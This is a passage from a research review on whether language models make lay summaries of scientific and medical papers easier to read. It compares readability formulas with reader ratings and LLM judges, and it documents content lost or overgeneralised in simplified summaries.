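The clearest contrary evidence comes from a task with no lay reader. Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, collected 35,626 one- or two-sentence notes that researchers had added to the reference lists of review articles to explain what a cited paper contributed. They asked five models to write such notes from the papers' abstracts. The prompt described the model as an expert scientific assistant who writes "bibliography annotations", and included five human examples and the length of the human note.

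| Text | FKGL | Dale-Chall | Words per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' notes | 15.3 | 13.1 | 22.2 |
| Abstracts | 16.2 | 13.7 | 26.0 |
| Llama 4 | 18.1 | 13.5 | 33.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 19.2 | 14.5 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.7 | 14.9 | 26.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 22.9 | 15.9 | 24.6 |
| gpt-oss | 23.8 | 15.8 | 37.9 |

All five models' notes scored as harder to read than the researchers' notes on every formula tested, and nearly always as harder than the abstracts too. Lyu and Ke say the models' notes were harder than the abstracts on all metrics, but Llama 4's notes scored as slightly easier to read on Dale-Chall.

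Some of these averages are unreliable. Qwen 3's notes averaged 153 words with a standard deviation of 1,799, so a few outputs must have run to many thousands of words. Gemma 3 offers a better comparison because its notes averaged 29 words, close to the researchers' 25. Its notes still scored almost four grades harder than the researchers'. Longer sentences account for about 2.4 of those grades and longer words for the rest.

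The study is evidence against the idea that language models lower readability grades whatever the task. Even with five human examples and the human length in the prompt, the models' sentences were still longer on average than the human ones. This does not contradict the finding about lay summaries, because nobody asked these models to write for the public.

Grant abstracts show a similar pattern. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) estimates how much of each US federal research grant abstract a language model had written. Abstracts with more model involvement had worse Flesch scores, among both proposals and funded awards. This is only a correlation, and the researchers who rely most on a model may also write about harder subjects or may have written densely before they used one.

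### Answers to patients' questions

The newest models in this literature appear mostly in studies of patient education, where researchers type in a question and score the answer. In *Mapping the Reliability-Readability Gap in the Education of Patients*, Lu, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave six models 30 prompts about the eye disease age-related macular degeneration in October and November 2025. The average FKGL ranged from 10.0 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 15.4 for Qwen3-Max, with ChatGPT-5.1 at 12.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 11.7. In *Evaluation of Five Large Language Models for Parental Education in Pediatric Anesthesia*, Pu, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked 33 questions in parents' everyday language and got averages from 8.7 for ChatGPT-5 to 12.5 for Perplexity. No model in either study averaged as low as sixth grade on any formula.

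These levels partly reflect the prompts. More than half of the eye-disease prompts came from clinical guidelines, and some were bare headings such as "AMD Treatment Protocols", which a model could reasonably take for a doctor's query. But the audience does not explain everything, since DeepSeek-V3.2's answers to the parents' questions scored more than two grades harder than its answers to the eye-disease prompts.

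Neither study reports sentence length, but it can be calculated. FKGL and Flesch Reading Ease use the same two features with different weights, so a pair of average scores gives two equations with two unknowns. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, with an FKGL of 11.70 and a Flesch score of 28.87, they are

0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) = 27.29

1.015 × (words per sentence) + 84.6 × (syllables per word) = 177.97

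and the solution is about 10 words per sentence and 1.98 syllables per word. The method works well where the true values are known. For Copilot in the study by Mondal and colleagues, it gives 12.5 words and 1.85 syllables, and the measured averages were 12.4 and 1.85.

By this calculation, ChatGPT-5 and ChatGPT-5.1 wrote sentences of 11 to 12 words, about half the length of those in the authors' prostate cancer summaries. Lists may be part of the reason, because a bullet point counts as a very short sentence. Qwen3-Max's sentences were longer, at 21 words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ChatGPT-5.1 wrote short sentences, but their words averaged nearly two syllables, as long as those in the human lay summaries that Mondal and colleagues collected.

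When sentences get shorter but words get longer, one formula can show drift towards easier text while another shows drift towards harder text. *Comparing the Readability and Content Quality of Online Patient Education Materials* compared ChatGPT's answers about breast surgery with existing web pages for patients. ChatGPT's default answers were easier than the web pages by FKGL (a median of 10.0 against 10.8) but harder by Flesch Reading Ease (43 against 51). Flesch Reading Ease gives more weight to word length relative to sentence length. An extra tenth of a syllable per word cancels out a cut of three words per sentence in FKGL, but a cut of more than eight in Flesch Reading Ease. Solving the two equations with these medians, which is rougher than using averages, gives ChatGPT shorter sentences than the web pages (about 11 words against 19) but longer words (1.8 syllables against 1.6).

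*Assessing ChatGPT vs. evidence-based online responses for polycystic ovary syndrome self-management* found no reliable difference in readability between ChatGPT's default answers (median FKGL 12.6) and answers from evidence-based sources (11.5). *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026) tested whether models' unprompted answers would be at least as readable as physicians' answers, and concluded that better readability "is not an intrinsic property of LLM output".

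Models can write more simply when asked. Simplified ChatGPT answers had a median FKGL of 5.8 in the breast surgery study and 8.6 in the one on polycystic ovary syndrome. Starting from an easy source also helps make the output simpler. In *Bridging the Health Literacy Gap for Patients With Oral Cancer*, three chatbots rewrote British hospital web pages that already averaged 6.8, and their versions averaged between 3.8 and 5.0.

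Other instructions can push the grade level back up. *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026) tested health-record summaries written for patients and found that their grade level rose substantially when the prompt contained explicit constraints. Retrieving extra medical information raised it slightly further. Sentence length stayed about the same, but the number of medical terms nearly doubled. Each of those terms came with a lay definition, so some of what raised the grade level may have helped readers, as in the sepsis example.

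### When drift appears, and in which features

The table lists the studies that report enough detail to compare. They are ordered by instruction, from a bare question to a detailed request for simpler text, with the expert task last. Where a cell has two values, the first is the model's.

| Study and model | Instruction | Comparison text | Sentence length (words) | Word commonness | Formula scores |
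|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues: six models of 2025 | Question or topic only | None; sixth-grade target | About 10 to 21 (calculated) | Not measured | FKGL 10.0 to 15.4 |
| *Comparing the Readability and Content Quality of Online Patient Education Materials*: ChatGPT | Default answers | Patient web pages | About 11 v. 19 (calculated) | Not measured; words longer | FKGL 10.0 v. 10.8; Flesch 43 v. 51 |
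| Markowitz: GPT-4 | PNAS guidance; readers are scientists in other fields | Authors' statements | Not reported | 75.5% v. 69.8% common words | Flesch 17.6 v. 12.9 |
| Goldsack and colleagues: five open models | "Suitable for non-experts" | No human scores | Not reported | Not reported | FKGL 10.4 to 14.1 |
| Rinderknecht: ChatGPT-4, simple prompt | Layman's terms | Authors' summaries | 22 v. 22 | Not measured; words shorter | FKGL 14 v. 16 |
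| Rinderknecht: ChatGPT-4, extended prompt | Highest Flesch score, sixth grade | Authors' summaries | 20 v. 22 | Not measured; words shorter | FKGL 12 v. 16 |
| Mondal and colleagues: six chatbots | Sixth to eighth grade | Published lay summaries | 12.4 to 19.8 v. 19.9 | Not measured; words shorter | FKGL 7.4 to 12.9 v. 15.1 |
| Githinji and colleagues: Mistral, Qwen | Split sentences, replace jargon | Human rewrites | 20.5 and 20.2 v. 23.4 | Figures conflict | Easier on four formulas, harder on two |
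| Lyu and Ke: five open models | Notes for experts | Researchers' notes | 25 to 38 v. 22 | Less common, by Dale-Chall | FKGL 18.1 to 23.8 v. 15.3 |

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from which human texts they use for comparison. When nobody specified a reading level or an expert audience, the models' average or median FKGL was nearly always between 9 and 15. Such output looks easy beside lay summaries by researchers, which score around 15 or 16, but ordinary or slightly hard beside web pages for patients, which score around 11. The evidence for drift towards easier text is therefore strongest when a GPT-4 model summarises a paper for non-specialists and the comparison text is by the paper's own authors.

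No single feature changes in every case. GPT-4 used more common words than the PNAS authors did. It also used shorter words than the prostate cancer researchers, but its sentences were about as long as theirs. Short sentences are more typical of some 2025 chatbots, but these chatbots often still use long words, and most of the studies that tested them had no human text for comparison. A stronger test would give one current model a single neutral prompt and compare its summaries with summaries of the same papers written by an author and by a professional editor. It would report sentence length, word length and word frequency separately.

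## Do readability scores track how readable a lay summary is?

Readability scores track how readable a lay summary is only weakly, and FKGL does worse than several other formulas. Cachola and colleagues compared FKGL scores with people's ratings of how easy 60 science summaries were to read and found a correlation of 0.16, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Formulas that depend mostly on words did better, and language models acting as judges did better still. A model's summaries can therefore score two grades easier than human ones, as ChatGPT-4's did for prostate cancer research, without readers finding them any easier.

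### Eight formulas against readers' ratings

The ratings came from an earlier study by August and colleagues (2024), in which Mechanical Turk workers rated the reading ease of each summary from 1 to 5. The summaries covered ten papers that were popular on r/science, a Reddit forum where the public discusses research. Each paper had two summaries by experts and four by GPT-3. Cachola and colleagues averaged the ratings for each summary and compared the averages with scores from eight readability formulas. They then had five openly available language models, called LLM judges in this role, rate the same summaries on the same scale.

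| Measure | Correlation with readers' ratings |
|---|---|
| Dale-Chall | 0.37 |
| Coleman-Liau | 0.36 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 0.29 |
| Gunning Fog | 0.21 |
| FKGL | 0.16 |
| Spache | 0.13 |
| Automated Readability Index | 0.10 |
| Linsear Write | −0.06 |
| LLM judges (five models) | 0.45 to 0.56 |

FKGL accounts for less than 3% of the variation in ratings, Dale-Chall for about 14%, and the best judge, Llama 3.3 70B, for about 31%. These shares are the squares of each measure's correlation with the ratings.

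Sentence length seems to weaken the formulas' correlations. Flesch Reading Ease gives relatively more weight to word length than FKGL does, and its correlation is nearly twice as strong. Dale-Chall and Coleman-Liau, at the top of the table, depend mostly on words. The Automated Readability Index, which fell by six grades when the sepsis sentence was split in two, is near the bottom. Spache fits this explanation less well because it also counts unfamiliar words. But its author designed it for primary-school books, and its word list probably treats most scientific vocabulary as equally hard.

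These figures are all imprecise because they come from only 60 summaries. Standard 95% intervals run from about −0.10 to 0.40 for FKGL and from 0.13 to 0.57 for Dale-Chall. The true intervals are probably wider, since the summaries come in sets of six, with each set about one paper. Llama 3.3 70B's lead over FKGL was statistically significant, but its leads over Dale-Chall and Coleman-Liau were not.

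The summaries may also have been too alike for any formula to do well, since two thirds of the ratings were 4 or 5. In *Conceptual and Empirical Bases of Readability Formulas*, Anderson and Davison (1986) describe a well-known study in which features of the text accounted for 80 to 85% of the variation in students' responses. Its texts ranged very widely in difficulty. When two other researchers repeated the study with seventh-graders and texts suitable for them, the figure fell to between 20 and 40%. A formula could separate a primer from a physics textbook and still be nearly useless for ranking lay summaries, which is what comparing a model with a human writer requires.

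The ratings also measure only how easy the text felt to read. Nobody tested whether the readers understood it, and a text can feel easy to someone who has misread it. A measure that matched the ratings perfectly could still miss a comprehension gap like the one Guo and colleagues reported.

### Why a children's summary scored worse than a liver abstract

Cachola and colleagues then scored ten collections of scientific text, this time without human raters. The table compares each collection's average FKGL with its average rating from Llama 3.3 70B, where 5 is easiest. Ranks run from 1 (easiest) to 10.

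| Collection | Intended readers | FKGL (rank) | LLM judge (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science Journal for Kids | Children | 8.4 (1) | 4.40 (1) |
| arXiv abstracts | Experts | 11.5 (2) | 1.31 (10) |
| eLife digests | General | 11.9 (3) | 3.18 (5) |
| Cochrane lay summaries | General | 14.1 (4) | 3.49 (2) |
| PubMed abstracts | Experts | 14.1 (5) | 1.99 (8) |
| EurekAlert press releases | Journalists | 14.9 (6) | 3.21 (4) |
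| SciNews reports | General | 15.0 (7) | 3.37 (3) |
| CELLS lay summaries | General | 15.4 (8) | 2.23 (6) |
| PLOS lay summaries | General | 15.4 (9) | 2.06 (7) |
| SciTLDR one-sentence summaries | Experts | 15.7 (10) | 1.86 (9) |

The arXiv abstracts rank second for readability on FKGL, ahead of every collection for adult lay readers, but the judge put them last. The FKGL ranking is clearly wrong, even without human ratings, because the abstracts were written by researchers for other researchers.

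Two texts show how such results arise. One is a summary for children about a machine that would generate electricity from wind by imitating the fluttering leaves of a cottonwood tree. It explains why people might want such a machine (ordinary turbines are noisy and can kill birds and bats), what the researchers built, and that it produced too little electricity to be useful. The summary's FKGL is 16.5, which is graduate level. The judge gave it 4 out of 5.

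Cachola and colleagues attribute the bad score to long words such as "harvesting" and "electricity", but long sentences matter more. The first three sentences average about 30 words each and 1.65 syllables per word, which gives an FKGL of about 15.5. The same words in 15-word sentences would score below 10.

The other text is a PubMed abstract about measuring GCDC, an acid found in bile, in the blood of patients with obstructive jaundice. A reader needs to know that "hepatocyte apoptosis" means the death of liver cells and to follow a description of laboratory methods. Its FKGL is 10.0, more than six grades easier than the children's summary, but the judge gave it 1 out of 5.

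Short acronyms are part of the reason. The abstract spells out "glycochenodeoxycholic acid" once and then repeats the acronym GCDC, which syllable-counting software probably counts as one syllable, although it has four when read aloud. Cachola and colleagues noticed that acronyms tend to improve FKGL scores, and this may also have improved the scores of the arXiv abstracts.

The abstract's headings probably lowered its grade level too. "Introduction" and "Methodology" each end in a full stop, so a program may count them as one-word sentences. With them, the first eight sentences average about 12 words. Leaving them out raises the average to about 16 words and the score by 1.5 grades. A journal could make all its abstracts score as easier to read by changing the punctuation of its headings.

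### How easy are the human summaries?

The judge's scores for PLOS and CELLS are more troubling for research on drift. Both collections consist of lay summaries, but they scored only slightly above PubMed abstracts (2.06 and 2.23 against 1.99). Cochrane's lay summaries averaged 3.49 and eLife's digests 3.18. Cachola and colleagues recommend that researchers stop treating PLOS and CELLS as plain-language collections. The BioLaySumm competition had used PLOS every year.

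This rests on a single LLM judge, and the two results are not independent, because about half of CELLS comes from PLOS journals. However, the judge ranked the children's summaries first and all three expert collections in the bottom half, as expected. PLOS and CELLS also score more than a grade harder than PubMed abstracts on FKGL, although FKGL is a poor measure of readability. In Guo and colleagues' sample from CELLS, the human lay summaries did not score significantly easier than the scientific abstracts.

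If the human summaries read much like abstracts, a model can "beat the human baseline" just by following its instructions. This is another reason to doubt whether GPT-4's advantage over CELLS would hold against summaries written for the public.

Choosing a better baseline does not make FKGL a reliable measure of readability. If a model's lay summaries averaged grade 13, they would score about one grade lower than Cochrane's, more than two lower than CELLS's, and one higher than eLife's. Yet the judge rated Cochrane's summaries the easiest of all the collections for adults, so scoring a lower grade than Cochrane might make no difference to a reader.

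A hard-to-read human baseline also makes it unlikely that easy writing explains why readers understood the human-written summaries better in Guo and colleagues' study. The doubts about the source of the questions and the length of the summaries therefore matter more.

### Random full stops

FKGL can also improve when a text gets plainly worse. In *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*, Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021) used six crude edits to damage the output of five programs that simplify news sentences. For example, they inserted a full stop at a random point or replaced the longest word in a sentence with "the". They applied each edit to between 10% and 100% of the sentences and averaged the results over 100 runs.

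FKGL uses only the average sentence length, so it makes no difference where the full stop goes. Put one after "severe" in the original sepsis sentence, and the result is gibberish:

> The drug reduced mortality among adults with severe. Sepsis within ninety days, but it also raised the risk of neutropenia at the higher dose.

Its FKGL is still 8.8, the same as when the full stop falls between the two clauses.

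The table gives the results for Dress-Ls, which had the best BLEU and SARI scores of the five programs. Both measures compare a text with human-written versions, and higher scores are better.

| Edit to Dress-Ls output | FKGL | BLEU | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.02 | 0.237 | 0.363 |
| Random full stop in 10% of sentences | 4.54 | 0.233 | 0.363 |
| Random full stop in every sentence | 1.42 | 0.195 | 0.361 |
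| Random full stop and longest word replaced, in every sentence | 0.16 | 0.171 | 0.360 |

The smallest edit, which added random full stops to a tenth of the sentences, matters most in practice because it was enough to put Dress-Ls first on all three measures. Before this edit, another program, Hybrid, had a better FKGL (4.78) than Dress-Ls. With both edits in every sentence, Hybrid's FKGL fell to −0.07, nominally a reading level below the start of school.

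Researchers often report several metrics in the hope that one will catch what another misses. BLEU fell when the damage was severe, by more than a quarter in the worst case, but barely moved at 10%. SARI hardly changed in any case. The longest word in a medical summary might well be the name of the disease, yet replacing it with "the" can raise one part of SARI, the score for single added words, because "the" is likely to appear in the human version too.

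No sensible developer would insert random full stops, but Tanprasert and Kauchak worry about programs that get the same benefit as a side effect, because any program that habitually splits sentences will tend to score well on FKGL. They suggest that researchers report sentence length and syllables per word separately, to describe what a program does, and stop using FKGL to decide which program is best.

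Other readability formulas share FKGL's problem. Cardon and Doğruöz (2025), in *Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification*, compared eight formulas and 1,066 other features, including word frequency, grammar and the links between sentences, with human ratings of simplicity for 600 simplified sentences and 500 simplified paragraphs. No measure reached a correlation of 0.3 with the ratings, and none of the formulas was among the ten strongest measures. For paragraphs, the strongest measure was the number of words. With more than a thousand measures tested, the highest correlations are probably due partly to chance, so even these low figures may be too high.

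Cardon and Doğruöz conclude that the field lacks a clear definition of what it is trying to measure. Judges may call a text simple because it is short, because it is fluent or because it explains its terms, and no single count will track all three. The ratings may also be inconsistent, so the low correlations Cardon and Doğruöz report between ratings and formulas may not be due to the formulas alone.

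### Rewriting a text to improve its score

This weakness was discovered decades ago. Kincaid and colleagues had not tested whether rewriting a Navy passage to improve its score made it easier to understand. Seven years later, Duffy and U'Ren (1982) tested this for the Navy in *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension*.

They took eight passages from a standard reading test and produced three new versions of each. In the first, they replaced harder words with words from lists of common vocabulary. In the second, they rewrote every sentence as a simple sentence with no more than two phrases, which cut the average sentence length from 21.3 words to 9.8. The third combined both changes. This was a fairly generous test because they followed ordinary advice on plain writing instead of tailoring the text to the formula.

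On FKGL, the originals averaged grade 11.5. Simpler words brought that down to 10.1, simpler sentences to 7.3, and both together to 5.5. More than a thousand Navy recruits then read the passages under different conditions:

- When recruits saw the questions before reading, simpler words raised their scores from 60.0% to 63.3%. Simpler sentences gave no significant benefit.
- Under time pressure, simpler words helped the weakest readers by about five percentage points.
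- When recruits had to fill in missing words, the fully simplified version beat the original by 1.5 points, which was not significant.
- When recruits had to answer from memory, simpler words helped the weaker readers by about 13 points. Stronger readers gained almost nothing.

Shortening sentences improved FKGL most but never produced a significant gain in comprehension. The only large gain came from the change that improved FKGL least. That gain may be partly due to the questions, whose vocabulary Duffy and U'Ren simplified to match the passages.

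FKGL still predicted which passages were hard. Within three of the four versions, recruits did better on passages with easier scores, with correlations between −0.57 and −0.84, although eight passages is a very small sample. Duffy and U'Ren suggest that a careful writer may use simple words and short sentences but also organises the material well and gives examples. The formula reflects only the simple words and short sentences, but readers may benefit mainly from the organisation and examples, and shortening sentences does not improve the organisation.

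Researchers who studied schoolbooks reached similar conclusions. Davison and Kantor (1982) compared four texts for adults with versions adapted for less skilled readers, but did not test the texts on readers. They judged that some changes, such as splitting complex sentences, had made the texts harder to understand. The best adaptations came from people who wrote conscientiously and did not try to hit a score.

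In *Preferences for and Comprehension of Original and Readability-Adapted Materials*, Green and Olsen (1986) gave 58 second-graders original stories and versions adapted to satisfy readability formulas. The children understood both about equally well and tended to prefer the originals. In one original, the big hippos wait every morning for Little Hippo to wake up "so they could take care of him". The adaptation puts the reason in a separate sentence, "They wanted to take care of him", so the child has to work out that this is why they were waiting.

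These experiments used stories and general passages, not biomedical research. Duffy and U'Ren accept that plain-writing rules can help when readers do not know much of the vocabulary and the sentences are extremely complex, as is the case with many scientific abstracts. The evidence that shorter sentences do little is therefore more likely to apply to lay summaries than the evidence that simpler words do little.

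Together with the correlations for the eight formulas, this gives some reason to think that a better score is stronger evidence of readability when it comes from more familiar words than when it comes from shorter sentences. The common words in GPT-4's PNAS statements may have made them easier to read. Copilot's 12-word sentences, with words as long as those in the human summaries, are weaker evidence of easier reading. In the comparison by Githinji and colleagues, the two language models scored better on FKGL and the human writers scored better on Dale-Chall. The Dale-Chall result probably deserves more weight.

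Word length is only a rough guide to familiarity, however. Anderson and Davison point out that many long, rare words, such as "unladylike" and "helplessness", are easy because readers can work out their meaning from their parts. Some short words, such as "tort", are difficult.

### Do LLM judges escape the problem?

An LLM judge can, in principle, detect whether a summary explains its terms. One of the 60 rated summaries was about diagnosing acute respiratory distress syndrome from a patient's breath. Readers gave it an average of 4.05 out of 5, but its FKGL was 13.9, and most of the other formulas also placed it at college level or above. The summary describes the syndrome as "a very serious lung disease", which helps readers but doesn't improve the score. All five LLM judges gave it 4 or 4.5. Llama 3.3 70B cited clear explanations as its reason, although a model's stated reason is not always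 what produced its answer.

Belem and colleagues also found, across five datasets, that measures based on language models agreed with human judgments better than surface formulas did. The best rank correlation was 0.73, but no single judge was best on every dataset. But Cardon and Doğruöz describe a 2024 study by Engelmann and colleagues in which Dale-Chall matched human judgments better than GPT-3.5 did. The judges that Cachola and colleagues tested are now old, so a current model might do better than 0.56.

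The judges' scores depend on the prompt, and Cachola and colleagues tried three. When the prompt listed guidelines for good science communication, Gemma 7B's correlation with readers fell from 0.54 to 0.33, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 0.45 to 0.56. Llama 3.3 70B did best with the simplest prompt, at 0.59. But with that prompt the models sometimes tried to calculate FKGL or another formula instead of judging the text, which the researchers' preferred prompt told them not to do.

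That instruction seems to have worked reasonably well. Cachola and colleagues sorted the texts in the ten collections into easy and hard, once by FKGL and once by Llama's rating. The two methods agreed only a little more often than expected by chance, with a kappa of 0.17 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Llama also gave low ratings to the one-sentence SciTLDR summaries, so its ratings did not depend only on shortness.

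Other surface features could still sway a judge. In *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) looked for such effects in a different task, judging research quality. They had three ChatGPT models score 99,277 journal articles from their titles and abstracts, using the criteria of the Research Excellence Framework, the UK's national assessment of university research. They checked whether the scores rose with the abstract's FKGL.

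ChatGPT gave significantly higher scores to abstracts that were harder to read in 23 of 34 fields. Experts' scores rose with FKGL in only nine fields and fell in six. The contrast is partly an artefact. The official scores for individual articles no longer exist, so Kousha and Thelwall had to give each article its department's average score, which blurs any link between an article's style and its score.

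A more direct comparison covered six health and life science fields, with 500 articles in each. ChatGPT's scores again correlated more strongly with FKGL than the human scores did. In clinical medicine, the correlation was 0.33 for ChatGPT and 0.12 for the human scores. The human scores were Thelwall's own estimates, not the official assessors' scores, so they reflect one person's taste.

The study did not test whether rewriting an abstract changed its score. Difficult prose may go with complicated methods, and ChatGPT may have given higher scores because of the methods. Citations offer a partial check, since better research should on average attract more of them. In several biomedical and technical fields, ChatGPT's scores rose with FKGL while citation rates mostly did not, which makes it less likely that the harder-to-read abstracts simply described better work.

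An LLM judge that favours dense prose when rating research quality may not favour it when rating reading ease. It might instead reward short sentences and a friendly tone, whether or not the text explains anything. The direct test would be to repeat Tanprasert and Kauchak's method on the judges by splitting the sentences of a lay summary, or removing its definitions, and checking whether the rating follows the sentence length or the explanations. Cachola and colleagues did not edit the summaries this way. They recommend using LLM judges alongside Dale-Chall and Coleman-Liau, and dropping FKGL for lay summaries.

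## What content can be lost while the readability score improves?

A writer can improve a readability score by putting things more simply or by leaving things out. Either method can produce the same FKGL.

### One trial, three versions

Here is an invented trial result that explains its one technical term:

> Researchers gave two hundred adolescents with severe asthma either a new inhaler or a placebo, an identical inhaler with no drug in it. Over six months, those with the new inhaler had about a fifth fewer asthma attacks than the others. The inhaler may slow growth, but the study was too short to be certain.

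It has 55 words and 85 syllables in three sentences, which gives an FKGL of 9.8. Three small edits, each made to this original, all improve the score:

| Edit | New FKGL | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "but the study was too short to be certain" | 9.4 | The reason for the doubt about growth |
| Replace "adolescents with severe asthma" with "people with asthma" | 9.1 | Which patients the result is about |
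| Delete the explanation of "placebo" | 8.6 | What the inhaler was compared with |

The first edit removes nine words but lowers the score by only 0.4 of a grade. Shorter sentences lower it by 1.2 grades, but most of the deleted words were short, so the average word length rises, which adds back about 0.7.

Explaining a term does not have to worsen the score. Reversing the third edit by adding the explanation of "placebo" inside the first sentence raises the FKGL by 1.2 grades. But if the explanation is a separate sentence, "A placebo has no drug in it", the FKGL is 7.4, which is better than with no explanation.

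Now shorten the whole passage by deleting words and adding none:

> Researchers gave adolescents with severe asthma a new inhaler or a placebo. Those with the new inhaler had fewer asthma attacks. The inhaler may slow growth.

A third version goes further and overgeneralises:

> The new inhaler cuts asthma attacks. People with asthma should ask for it.

| | Faithful and explained | Shortened | Overgeneralised |
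|---|---|---|---|
| FKGL | 9.8 | 7.8 | 4.2 |
| Participants | 200 adolescents with severe asthma | Adolescents with severe asthma | "People with asthma" |
| Comparison | Placebo, explained | Placebo, unexplained | Missing |
| Length of study | Six months | Missing | Missing |
| Benefit | About a fifth fewer attacks | Fewer attacks | "Cuts asthma attacks" |
| Possible harm | May slow growth; study too short to be certain | May slow growth | Missing |
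| Recommendation | None | None | Ask for the inhaler |

Everything in the shortened version is true, but a parent could not tell from it whether the benefit was large or tiny. The overgeneralised version has by far the best readability score, but it recommends the inhaler to adults and to people with mild asthma, groups nobody studied, and does not mention that the inhaler might slow a child's growth.

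### Omitted facts

*InfoLossQA* (Trienes, Joseph and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed count of omitted facts. The researchers had GPT-4 simplify 104 abstracts of randomised trials and hired three linguistics students to find what was lost. Two students checked each text independently. A trial abstract contains far more detail than most patients want, so the students imagined a patient who could benefit from understanding the trial and noted the losses that would matter to that person. For each loss, they wrote a question that the simplified text did not fully answer and answered it from the original.

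Of the 1,000 questions they wrote, nearly ten per abstract, 25.9% were about information that GPT-4 had deleted and 74.1% were about information that it had made too vague. In one trial, arm-cranking exercise improved how well an artery in the arm worked, and the improvement was greater when participants also received a treatment called EMS on their legs. GPT-4 wrote that the combination improved "arm function", which a patient could easily take to mean stronger arms. The vaguer phrase is also shorter, so it improves the FKGL.

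Most of the loss came from vaguer wording, so it is hard to detect from a summary's length. GPT-4's versions were only 13% shorter than the abstracts.

Losses most often concerned the methods (41.7% of the questions) and least often the conclusions (3.5%). About a third of all questions asked how the researchers had done something, and a quarter asked for a more specific description, such as what kind of hip surgery the patients had. About a quarter of the questions about deletions concerned results or reasons, compared with less than 5% of those about vagueness.

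Some omissions are deliberate and sensible, like the statistics, such as p-values, that Cochrane's writers must leave out of lay summaries. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (2026), which describes an entry in a text simplification competition, reports that these summaries still keep important numbers, such as the number of participants. By that standard, a simplified text that omits the number of participants has lost content it should have kept.

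The students agreed only moderately about which sentences had lost content (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement). They did not check any simplifications written by people, so the study cannot show whether GPT-4 loses more content than a human writer would.

### Claims broadened beyond the study

Models often state a finding more broadly than the researchers did. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They called a conclusion generalised if it had any of these features:

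- It described a whole category of people or things without saying how many, as in "parental warmth is protective". Linguists call such a statement a generic.
- It reported a result in the present tense instead of the past.
- It recommended an action.

The table gives the share of texts with a generalised conclusion for 100 medical abstracts and some of the models' summaries of them.

| Text | Simple request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
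|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies worsened the results for every model in the table that got both requests, except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. That is weak support for recommending Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose rate was twice that of the abstracts, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.064). All ten models date from early 2025 or before.

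Peters and Chin-Yee also looked at 100 full medical articles that experts had summarised for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The expert summaries did not generalise significantly more than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the expert summaries.

A trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide concluded that two specific weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's version described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. It omitted the doses, the placebo, the 26 weeks and the lack of effect on body mass index, and added the word "safe". The conclusion shrank from 43 words to 18, which lowers the sentence-length part of FKGL by almost ten grades.

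Most of the counted cases may be milder than this, because the headline rates depend heavily on verb tense. In the breakdown for the four older models, the number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number that switched from past to present tense, for every model and prompt. One such summary took a finding that coffee "did not result in" significantly more irregular heartbeats and said that it "does not significantly increase" them. A change of tense barely affects a readability score and can worsen it, since "reduced" has two syllables and "reduces" has three. Peters and Chin-Yee did not ask for lay summaries or measure readability, so their results do not show that easier summaries overgeneralise more.

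Tense may not much affect how far lay readers generalise a finding either. Clelland and Haigh, in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, found that people rated generic headlines as slightly more generalisable than headlines with the word "some", but no more generalisable than past-tense headlines. They conclude that writers need to state a finding's limits explicitly. On this evidence, omitting "adolescents with severe asthma" from the inhaler summary matters more than changing "had fewer attacks" to "has".

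Scientists may also underestimate how broadly other people read generic claims. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees one-sentence conclusions, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Each appeared in generic, past-tense or hedged form. Compared with most of the scientists, laypeople thought the generic claims applied to more people and were more credible. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave even higher ratings.

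A generic claim doesn't specify how many people it covers, so the laypeople were not necessarily wrong. But a researcher who approves "the inhaler cuts asthma attacks" in a lay summary may understand it more narrowly than the patient who reads it.

### Dropped uncertainty and limits

Lost hedges are harder to count, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not measure them separately. They note that the broadened claims often still contained words such as "may" or "suggests", so a summary can sound cautious and still apply a finding to the wrong people.

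Short hedges have almost no effect on readability scores. In the shortened inhaler summary, changing "may slow growth" to "slows growth" slightly worsens the FKGL, from 7.8 to 8.0, because it removes a short word. A writer who wants a better score has more reason to cut a clause that explains the doubt, such as "but the study was too short to be certain". If only the "may" is left, the reader knows that there is some doubt but not whether it is serious.

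Trienes and colleagues found that details of the methods were lost, which is indirect evidence that a summary can lose content while its readability score improves. To judge how reliable a result is, readers need to know how many people took part and what the researchers compared. One of the students' questions was how the study had controlled for bias.

Hedging can also make a correction less persuasive. In two experiments on correcting health misconceptions, Hunsberger, Geraci and Vaid (2026), in *Communicating scientific findings with the public*, found that tentative explanations ("evidence suggests") helped, but assertive ones ("this is proven") changed people's beliefs more. Writers therefore have reason to drop the hedges from well-established findings but keep them for a single small trial, since readers are more likely to believe the assertive version even if the finding later turns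 out to be wrong.

### Missing background

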